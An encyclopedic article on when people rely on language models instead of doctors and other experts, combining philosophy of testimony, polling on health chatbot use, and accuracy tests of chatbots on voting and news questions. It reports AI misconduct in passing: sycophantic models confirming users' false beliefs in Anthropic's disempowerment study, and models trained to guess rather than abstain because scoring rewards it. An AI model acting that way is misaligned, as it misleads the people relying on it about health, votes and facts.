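# Deferring to language models in place of human experts

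## Why people rely on experts, and what changes when a language model answers

People defer to a language model when they believe its output because they think it is better placed to know than they are. A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, and services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such programs. People have always deferred to other people in this way, such as to doctors about illness, to lawyers about contracts, and to reporters about events they did not see themselves. When this is reasonable is a question in social epistemology, the part of the theory of knowledge that deals with what people learn from one another. Most of the literature in that field is older than chatbots and is about human experts.

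### Asking about a headache

A woman wakes at night with a bad headache and wants to know whether it can wait until morning. It usually can. About 90% of people in the United States have headaches at some point in their lives, and most of these headaches are harmless, according to *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, a June 2026 paper on software for family doctors. A few come from a bleed, a tumor or an infection. *Headaches*, a page on the Scottish health service's website NHS inform, lists signs that call for an ambulance or a trip to the emergency department, including sudden and very severe pain, a high fever with a stiff neck, slurred speech and new trouble with vision.

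If she reaches a doctor, the doctor will ask how fast the pain came on, whether she is pregnant and whether she has started a new medicine. The doctor can also look into her eyes for papilledema, a swelling of the optic nerve that is a warning sign she cannot see in a mirror. Even then, family doctors find it hard to pick out the dangerous cases, so researchers are writing software to help.

If she searches the web, she may well find the NHS inform page. The page is the same for everybody, so she has to decide for herself whether her symptoms match it, such as whether a pain that built up over twenty minutes counts as sudden.

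A model does the matching for her. She types a description and gets a recommendation in seconds, but that recommendation now depends on what she happened to type, and she may see a conclusion without the criteria behind it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK, some of whom had a model to help them. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. This was an extreme case, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old. The participants without a model could use whatever they normally would at home, and most searched the web or relied on what they already knew. That is the fair comparison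 for a headache at night, when few people have a neurologist to ask.

### Why nobody can check most of what they believe

Wherever she asks, the woman ends up believing something she has not checked and mostly could not check. Everyone holds beliefs like this. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of its carburetor, that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, since "intellect is too small and life too short".

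Philosophers call the source of such beliefs testimony, which means being told something, in speech or writing. Lipton (1998) points out in *The Epistemology of Testimony* that people know even their own birthdays only through others. David Hume, quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony.

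Hardwig argues that testimony can justify a belief. When a doctor tells a patient that a headache can wait, the doctor has evidence for the claim and the patient does not. But the patient can have good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons for it. Hardwig holds that this is enough to make the patient's belief rational, even if the patient has not done the inquiry, could not do it, could not judge its results and might not understand them. His main argument is that denying this leads to an absurd conclusion. In any complex culture more is known than one person can know, so if the patient's belief were irrational, most people's beliefs would be too, and they would become less rational the more the culture learned.

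Hardwig also claims, more strangely, that when B relies on A about p, B's reasons are not evidence for p at all. The case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence, and a chain of people who each rely on the next must end with someone who has examined the evidence. Worsnip reports in *Deference to Experts* that later philosophers have moved away from this view, because a reliable person's word is evidence in a perfectly good sense. Worsnip's reading of "evidence" seems more useful, but Hardwig's point about the chain still holds, because B's reasons depend on A's. It is harder to say who is at the end of the chain when B relies on a language model.

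Hardwig grants that B, if talented enough, could read up on a matter and decide for herself instead of relying on a given expert. But he argues that if she tried this on every matter, she would end up with crude and untested beliefs, even though Kant made "think for oneself" a maxim for avoiding error. He says a patient should not diagnose her own illness, even after reading a little about it. Experts also depend on other experts outside their own specialty. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team looked through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events, and many authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced.

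He allows exceptions. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, lies, or covers for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, the layperson may have to suspend judgment.

### Experts, authorities and how to choose between them

An expert is someone whose knowledge of a subject passes a high threshold compared with most people in the community, so being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough. This definition follows Goldman's *Experts* (2001), in which an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the subject than most people do, and can also work out answers to new questions.

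An epistemic authority is a source substantially better placed than a given person to know about a given subject, so the same source can be an authority for one person and not for another. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) borrows the example of a grandmother who is an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe, though she is not an expert on fish. Because the gap must be substantial, Jäger would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority can also lapse, as when a doctor whose advice has always been sound prescribes 4,000 pills a day. People also attribute authority to theories and instruments, but Jäger considers the authority of persons more basic. Whether a language model can have that kind of authority is an open question.

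Epistemic deference is believing something because a source says so, on the assumption that the source is better placed to know. It is warranted when a person has good reason to think the source is reliable on the question asked, even if the answer turns out to be false. For example, a patient with good reason to trust a doctor is still warranted in believing the diagnosis when the doctor misses a bleed.

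The practical difficulty is to recognize a good source. Worsnip describes a dilemma here. If "expert" means someone with the public standing of an expert, experts are easy to find, but some of them do not deserve trust. If it means someone who is reliably right, experts deserve trust, but finding them seems to take the very knowledge that one lacks. The problem is as old as Plato, whose Socrates wonders in the *Charmides* whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Hardwig thought that a layperson could catch only the more obvious quacks. Goldman is more hopeful. A novice lacks the expert's reasons, but she may have reasons of her own for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's, and he lists five kinds of evidence that could supply them:

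- The experts' arguments. A novice can seldom judge the premises, but she can notice that one expert meets every objection while the other leaves objections standing.
- Agreement by other experts. Their number counts only so far as they reached the view with some independence. A guru's thousand followers add nothing to the guru.
- Credentials and other appraisals by people who can judge competence, such as degrees, accreditations and work experience.
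- Interests and biases. Goldman cites research on reports about new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies that nonprofit organizations sponsored reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies sponsored.
- Track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best of the five. An ordinary person cannot predict an eclipse, but on the day she can look up and see whether the astronomer was right.

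The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views on whether people need evidence that a speaker is reliable before believing what they are told. Reductionists think they do, and argue that without this requirement it would be fine to believe a random blogger. Their opponents think people may believe what they hear unless something counts against it. Otherwise, they argue, a traveler could not take a stranger's word for the way to her hotel.

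Goldman shows that facts about the speaker matter on either view. In his example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and color of each passing car. You naturally believe him, but then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold is what philosophers call a defeater, evidence that cancels a reason to believe, here by showing that the source is unreliable. So it matters how a language model arrives at its output.

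### How a model produces an answer

A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers run an enormous body of text through it: web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training pushes up the sum

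log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gives to the second token after the first, and so on. Doing well at this takes a good deal of information about the world. To predict how a textbook sentence about sudden, blinding headaches ends, the numbers must somehow encode a link between such headaches and bleeding. But the formula has no term for truth. Where people often write something false, a model that predicts the false sentence scores well.

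At this stage a model can continue text but answers questions poorly, so the developer trains it further. In the standard method, human raters pick the better of two answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the model toward answers that this program scores highly. How much this improves accuracy depends on the raters. Someone without medical training can only reward what looks right, and may miss a wrong claim about hemorrhage that a neurologist would notice. In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater's opinion with an automatic check of the result. Much of recent models' skill in these fields comes from such checks, but no comparable check exists for whether this woman's headache can wait.

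When she sends her question, the model writes its reply one token at a time, often after lengthy intermediate reasoning. Tokens are usually chosen with some randomness, so the same question can get a different reply on another night. Many services also let the model search the web. The system runs a query and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Bean and colleagues included Command R+ to represent this approach. Search brings in recent facts and gives the reader links to follow, but it also makes the answer depend on which pages the search finds.

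A model gains fluency mostly in the first stage, and in every subject at once. Among people, talking smoothly about headaches usually takes years of learning about them, so fluency is some evidence of expertise. Goldman already thought it a poor guide, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have it too. In a model it is even weaker evidence, because a model can phrase a wrong answer well as easily as a right one. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a study from March 2026, tested a general-purpose model on symptom descriptions in Japanese, like those a layperson might enter when deciding what to do. In urgent cases the model repeatedly failed to give suitably urgent advice about dangerous symptoms, and the researchers warn that anyone who judged it by plausibility or conversational fluency could easily have missed this.

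### What a doctor has and a model may lack

A patient has several reasons to trust a doctor that require no effort from her. One is the doctor's licence, which rests on the judgment of other doctors and which a regulator can withdraw. Another is liability, since a doctor who gives a careless answer can lose money or a career. Bean and colleagues mention liability and oversight among the problems medical experts see in letting models advise patients directly. A patient cannot sue a model or have it struck off. She may be able to sue the company behind it, but that company is answering millions of people at once and has nobody attending to her case.

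A doctor also has a known field, so a patient can tell that a neurologist giving tax advice has left hers. Worsnip uses Nathan Ballantyne's term "epistemic trespassing" for experts who stray outside their field. It can be subtle, as when an epidemiologist claims special authority on how to weigh the risk of infection against a child's schooling. A model will answer questions about headaches, taxes and schooling in the same tone, and often nothing on the screen shows where its knowledge is weak.

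An expert can also examine the case, drawing out facts that a patient often does not know are important. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with eight human experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The experts scored 4.25 for the quality of their interviewing, and the best models scored 3.72. On objective measures of clinical competence, the experts outscored the strongest specialized medical model by an average of 37 percentage points. But the best models got higher ratings than the experts for diagnostic rigor (3.14 against 2.54) and expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22).

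Some of these gaps can be closed. A model can ask follow-up questions, some models can read a photograph, and a clinic can put a licensed doctor in charge of one. Licensed doctors can also be wrong, and a doctor can't examine the woman at three in the morning if she can't reach one.

### Believing an answer and handing over a decision

The discussion so far concerns theoretical authority, which is authority over what to believe. Philosophers distinguish it from practical authority, the power to decide. The two often go together, as in Jäger's example of the head of a fire department, who has the power to give orders because she knows more than others about fires. But a person can accept a model's theoretical authority without giving it practical authority. The woman with the headache may believe everything the model outputs about hemorrhage and still choose for herself whether to call an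 ambulance. A hospital that let a model assign ambulances would give it practical authority, because the model would have some control over who gets one.

In November 2026, AI company leaders publicly disagreed about power of this second kind. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he does not favor any surrender of human free will and that AI governing society differs from AI completing a task (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

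## Whether people ask models instead of experts, and whether they still check

About a third of US adults now ask chatbots health questions, and most of them also see doctors. The data are best for health because several research organizations poll on it regularly. Much of the evidence on law and money comes from AI companies' records of their own users.

### How many people ask

In a poll by the health policy research organization KFF (2026) in late February and early March, 32% of adults said they had asked AI for health advice in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports 34% from a Pew Research Center survey in June. A second KFF (2026) poll, in May, put monthly use at 29%. Two surveys from late 2025 gave lower figures. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports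 25% from a Gallup survey, and *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* (Fierce Healthcare) reports 22% from an earlier Pew survey. The questions differed, which probably explains some of the spread.

| Source | Fieldwork | What people reported | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever using a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
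| KFF | February–March 2026 | Using AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Using AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Raynes and Maese | October–December 2025 | Having used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| Fierce Healthcare | October 2025 | Getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |

In KFF's May poll, monthly use was up from 17% in June 2024, though 71% of adults still used AI for health only occasionally or never. Older sources remain more popular. In the March poll, 80% had sought health advice from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine. But search engines now often put an AI summary above the links, so some of those searchers also got their answer from a model.

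Wealthier and more educated adults are more likely to use chatbots for health, so the typical user is not someone shut out of medical care. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use them this way, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, as do 44% of college graduates, compared with 23% of people with a high school education or less. Use is also higher among adults under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%). AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share who hold that view at 64%. People with such worries are less likely to use chatbots for health, but 21% of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI still do.

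Fewer people use AI for politics. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a polling center, found in October 2026 that 21% of US adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Learning about a ballot issue is different from taking advice on it, but NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes some voters who asked a chatbot whom to vote for. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots sometimes recommended candidates. It is unclear which experts chatbots replace here, since few voters ever had a political scientist to consult. For news, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* put weekly use of chatbots at 7% across 48 countries and regions, and at 15% among people under 25.

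Anthropic searched about 639,000 conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026, each from a different user, for those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found about 38,000, or 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Personal finance therefore accounted for roughly 4,000 conversations, well under 1% of all the conversations searched. Legal questions had their own category but were not in the top four. Anthropic excluded requests for general information, so someone who asked how capital gains tax works would not be counted.

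A broader definition gives a much larger number. Anthropic (2026) let a Stanford laboratory study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May, which found that over half involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. These tasks were most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. But a lawyer drafting a contract would presumably count too, so this does not mean that people used Claude in place of an expert in half of the conversations.

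### Before a doctor, after one, or instead of one

The most common pattern is to ask a model before or after seeing a doctor. Raynes and Maese found that, among people who had asked AI about health in the past 30 days, 59% used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% used it afterwards, so at least 15% did both. Users under 30 were more likely to ask beforehand (69%) than those 65 and over (43%).

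Some people ask a model before deciding whether to seek medical care. Kikuchi and colleagues put this group at 15% of adults. In KFF's March poll, 41% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was to look things up before deciding on a visit.

People who ask a chatbot after seeing a doctor may be checking the doctor, but often they seem to be trying to understand what the doctor told them. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 22% of adults use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to make sense of lab results. For 28% of the users in KFF's March poll, a major reason was that they got test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Raynes and Maese found that 21% of recent users turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past, which is the closest of these figures to a measure of distrust. None of the figures isolates people who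 want a second opinion.

Some people ask a model instead of an expert. AP (2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections and consults ChatGPT about symptoms rather than calling her doctor. The best survey question on this comes from West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, because it asks about a provider "you otherwise would have seen". Fourteen percent of recent users said they had skipped such a visit.

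Raynes and Maese project that this 14% amounts to 14 million adults. But West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts the number of adults who have used AI for health at about 66 million, and 14% of that is only about 9 million. The larger projection must be based on a wider group of users. Either way, millions of people say they skipped a visit within a single month.

The rate is much higher by a looser measure. In KFF's March poll, 42% of people who had used AI for physical health did not follow up with a doctor, nor did 58% of those who had used it for mental health. But many of these people may not have needed a doctor. Someone whose mild headache is gone by morning has no reason to follow up, whether they asked a model about it or read a web page.

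The polls can't show what users would have done without AI. Nobody observed the same people with and without a chatbot, and the Gallup question relies on users to guess correctly whether they would otherwise have visited a doctor. Some clearly had no doctor available. In the March poll by KFF, 19% of users said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for asking AI, and 18% said that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Raynes and Maese found that 32% of users in households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, against 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. Without AI, people in that position would have searched the web, asked a relative or done nothing. Most users do not give cost or access as a major reason, however, and it is unknown how many of them would have seen a doctor, used a search engine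 or done nothing.

The question about skipped visits also leaves out visits that AI prompted, so the 14% would not reflect a case in which a chatbot correctly sent someone to the emergency room. Not every skipped visit is a loss, either. Raynes and Maese report that 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, although patients are not well placed to judge which tests were unnecessary.

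### Whether people check the answer

Many people use these answers without trusting them much. Raynes and Maese report that a third of recent users trusted AI health information, a third distrusted it, and the rest did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. KFF found higher trust in March, when 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. The difference is probably due partly to the answer options, since people can choose "a fair amount" without trusting AI very much. People can therefore use a model without deferring to it. Someone who distrusts it may read its answer as a list of ideas to take to a doctor.

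In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as were 69% of monthly users. Practice may make people better at this, but their confidence is poor evidence that they check what chatbots tell them.

Browsing records are better evidence because they show what people did. Pew Research Center examined the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a source link inside the summary in 1% of visits.

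This study was observational, so it can't establish that AI summaries stop people from checking. Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others, and people may have clicked less on those anyway. Even without a summary, people left about 85% of results pages without clicking on a result, so most of them were not reading sources before either. But the text they stop at may now be a model's synthesis instead of a few lines copied from somebody's page. The 1% figure seems the most informative, because it means that people almost never open the links a summary offers as support.

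Users can check a model's answer by challenging it in the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. In about 12% of them, Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code. Users gave more detailed instructions in those conversations, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Perhaps they saw less need to question work that looked finished. They may also have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague, which Anthropic could not see from the chat. Most users went back and forth with Claude to refine a reply, and they were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who did not.

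The Stanford researchers similarly found in Anthropic's later data that people usually adapted what Claude wrote and seldom used it word for word. That shows some involvement, but a person can rewrite every sentence of a letter to her landlord without checking whether its legal claims are correct.

### When people hand over their judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for extreme forms of this behavior in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic. The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone really values or does next, they mostly measured "disempowerment potential",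 meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes. They do not treat deference as bad in itself, and note that it is common and appropriate to see medical professionals as authorities.

To protect privacy, models read the conversations instead of people. A small model discarded conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In Anthropic's example, a user fears they have a rare disease because of generic symptoms. The rating is none if Claude replies that many conditions share those symptoms and advises seeing a doctor, and severe if it confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats.

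Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness, but in under 1% of those about software development. Since software came up in about 40% of all conversations, the low overall rates partly reflect how much people use Claude for programming, and the 5% rate is more relevant to someone asking about a headache.

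In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, users asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and they generally accepted the reply. But many were not really deferring to Claude. Beliefs most often went wrong through sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. The user brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on it. Users more rarely treated Claude as an outright authority, with phrases such as "I submit to your wisdom completely". This happened in about 1 in 3,900 conversations.

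The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had apparently done something out of line with their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a decision do not always come back to tell the chatbot. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. Approval fell below average when users regretted something they had done, but it stayed high when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they had not noticed.

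The reliability of these rates depends on the model that did the rating. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The data cover only one company's product and come from single conversations, so they don't show whether a user then took Claude's answer to a doctor.

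The researchers also examined more than 500,000 older conversations that users had chosen to rate. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. They could not tell whether the rise came from changes in Claude, in its users or in the kind of user who leaves a rating.

### What happens to trust in doctors

A model can also change what people think of the expert. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment led by Penn State researchers in which 135 US adults had an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot that played a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant named CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed. When CareBot agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment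 more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects occurred only when participants perceived Dr. Alex as more human-like. Disagreement increased perceived uncertainty especially strongly among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

Some of this reaction is sensible, since a patient has reason to be less sure when two sources disagree and she can't tell which is better. The impression of laziness is harder to justify, because a doctor who seeks a second opinion is doing extra work. Still, no real doctor took part, and the researchers measured impressions right after one session about everyday stress. A patient who has known her doctor for ten years may react differently.

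There is also evidence that AI helps the relationship between patients and doctors. Raynes and Maese found that 46% of people who had used AI for health felt more confident when talking to a provider or asking questions. *Patients using AI trust their doctors more* (Yesil, 2026) reports a survey of 546 people in China who had consulted generative AI about their health. Those who rated the AI's quality higher felt that they understood their eventual diagnosis better (a coefficient of 0.65), and those who understood it better trusted their physicians more (0.20). The indirect link between AI quality and trust is therefore 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13. A second indirect link, through the feeling that the AI had helped to confirm the diagnosis, is 0.69 × 0.15, or about 0.10. People who rated the AI higher also tended to say they judged the seriousness of their illness more realistically, and those who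 said this took a more active part in the consultation.

The title claims more than this survey can support. Everyone surveyed had used AI, so the survey can only compare people who thought well of it with people who thought less of it. People who rate chatbots generously may also rate doctors generously. The survey also used a convenience sample and relied entirely on self-reports. The Penn State study has the stronger design because it was an experiment, but the people in the Chinese survey had consulted AI about their own health and seen real physicians.

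There is weaker evidence that using AI leads people to see a doctor. KFF found that 58% of those who used AI for physical health later saw a doctor or other provider, but did not establish how many went because of the AI's answer. In the Gallup survey that Raynes and Maese report, 22% of users said AI had helped them identify health problems earlier, which for some presumably meant an earlier appointment.

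## How often the answers are right, and what is lost between the model and the person asking

People seldom check what a model tells them, so it matters a great deal how often it is right, which can mean several things. A model's accuracy is the share of complete, clearly worded questions it answers correctly. Its consistency is how dependably it gives the right answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. The accuracy of its users is how often people are right after consulting it, and this is what matters to the woman with the headache. Bean and colleagues found that a model can be very accurate on complete, clearly worded questions while the people who use it do no better than people who don't.

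### Questions about voting

Voting rules are useful for measuring accuracy because election offices publish the right answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the firm Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes McQue's NPR story.

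Error rates varied widely between chatbots. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each chatbot got the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, an especially serious mistake because a voter who relied on them could miss the chance to register.

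McQue reports that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the ordinary website. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now drew on voting information that the organization Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. Some of the October answers may predate that change.

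A stricter test in June gave worse results. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked the free versions of six models, with web search on, 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. They compared each response with a full answer they had written from official sources. In English, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong. Another 16% had the main point right but left something out, such as a required step, so a voter who relied on them could still have a ballot rejected. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

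The researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so these rates are probably worse than the national ones. They also used developer interfaces for five of the six models, so Anthropic's objection could apply here too. The models did much better with leading questions that contained a false claim about elections, such as one about tampering with voter rolls. No model agreed with such claims more than 4% of the time.

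Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found much higher failure rates when it asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | Errors that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
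| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The rates run from 6% to 90% largely because the researchers counted different things. The narrow counts seem more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, because a wrong deadline is much more likely than a poorly chosen source to keep that person from voting.

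### Questions about the news

The same caution applies to the widely quoted figure that 45% of AI answers about news have a significant problem. It comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists graded 2,709 answers.

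The figure includes poor sourcing and missing context as well as factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant faults in 31% of answers, such as a link that did not support the claim or no source at all. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked context that a non-expert would need. Gemini raised the average, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

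Bad sourcing still matters because links are a reader's main way to check an answer. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as a factual source, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. A reader who trusted Radio France would have had a bad reason to believe the answer.

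Assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, detailed figures, and questions where fact and opinion are hard to separate. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Many of the mistakes in the voting tests also came from old rules and dates. Laypeople can often tell that a subject changes quickly even if they know nothing else about it, so this is one of the few warning signs they can use.

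The study may have been harsh. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU wants regulators to hold AI companies to account, so the graders' employers had an interest in the result. The questions also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would add this request, and it may have caused some of the sourcing faults.

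The assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37%. All of these models are now old, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026. The same article reported that 10% of people surveyed use chatbots for news. The 45% figure is better treated as a record of mid-2025 than as a description of the assistants those people use.

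### Why models guess

Assistants in the EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's earlier test. They could presumably have avoided many of their errors by declining more often.

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Suppose that a right answer scores 1 and that both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

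p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and the score for "I don't know" is 0. Since p is never below 0, guessing never loses, and it gains whenever there is any chance of being right. A student facing a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers should fill in every box for the same reason. A developer who adjusts a model to do well on such tests will tend to get a model that answers when it should abstain.

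A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering is worthwhile only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A bad guess does little harm to someone who wants ideas for what might be wrong with her car. But someone who is wrongly told that her headache can wait may be seriously harmed, and she would be better off with "I can't tell from this, so call a nurse."

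Such a penalty helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, it will keep answering when it should stop. Scoring probably doesn't fully explain the fall in refusals. Companies also have commercial reasons to make assistants that answer, and some of the earlier refusals may have been unnecessary. A model that declined every medical question would make no medical errors, but it couldn't help someone who can't reach a doctor.

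### Asking the same question again

The tests so far mostly measured one answer to each question. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models are right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and are grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

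On a single try, the five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variations, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best score was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve problems in every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but didn't apply it reliably. The gap was far wider for the least consistent of the 18 models, at 80 percentage points.

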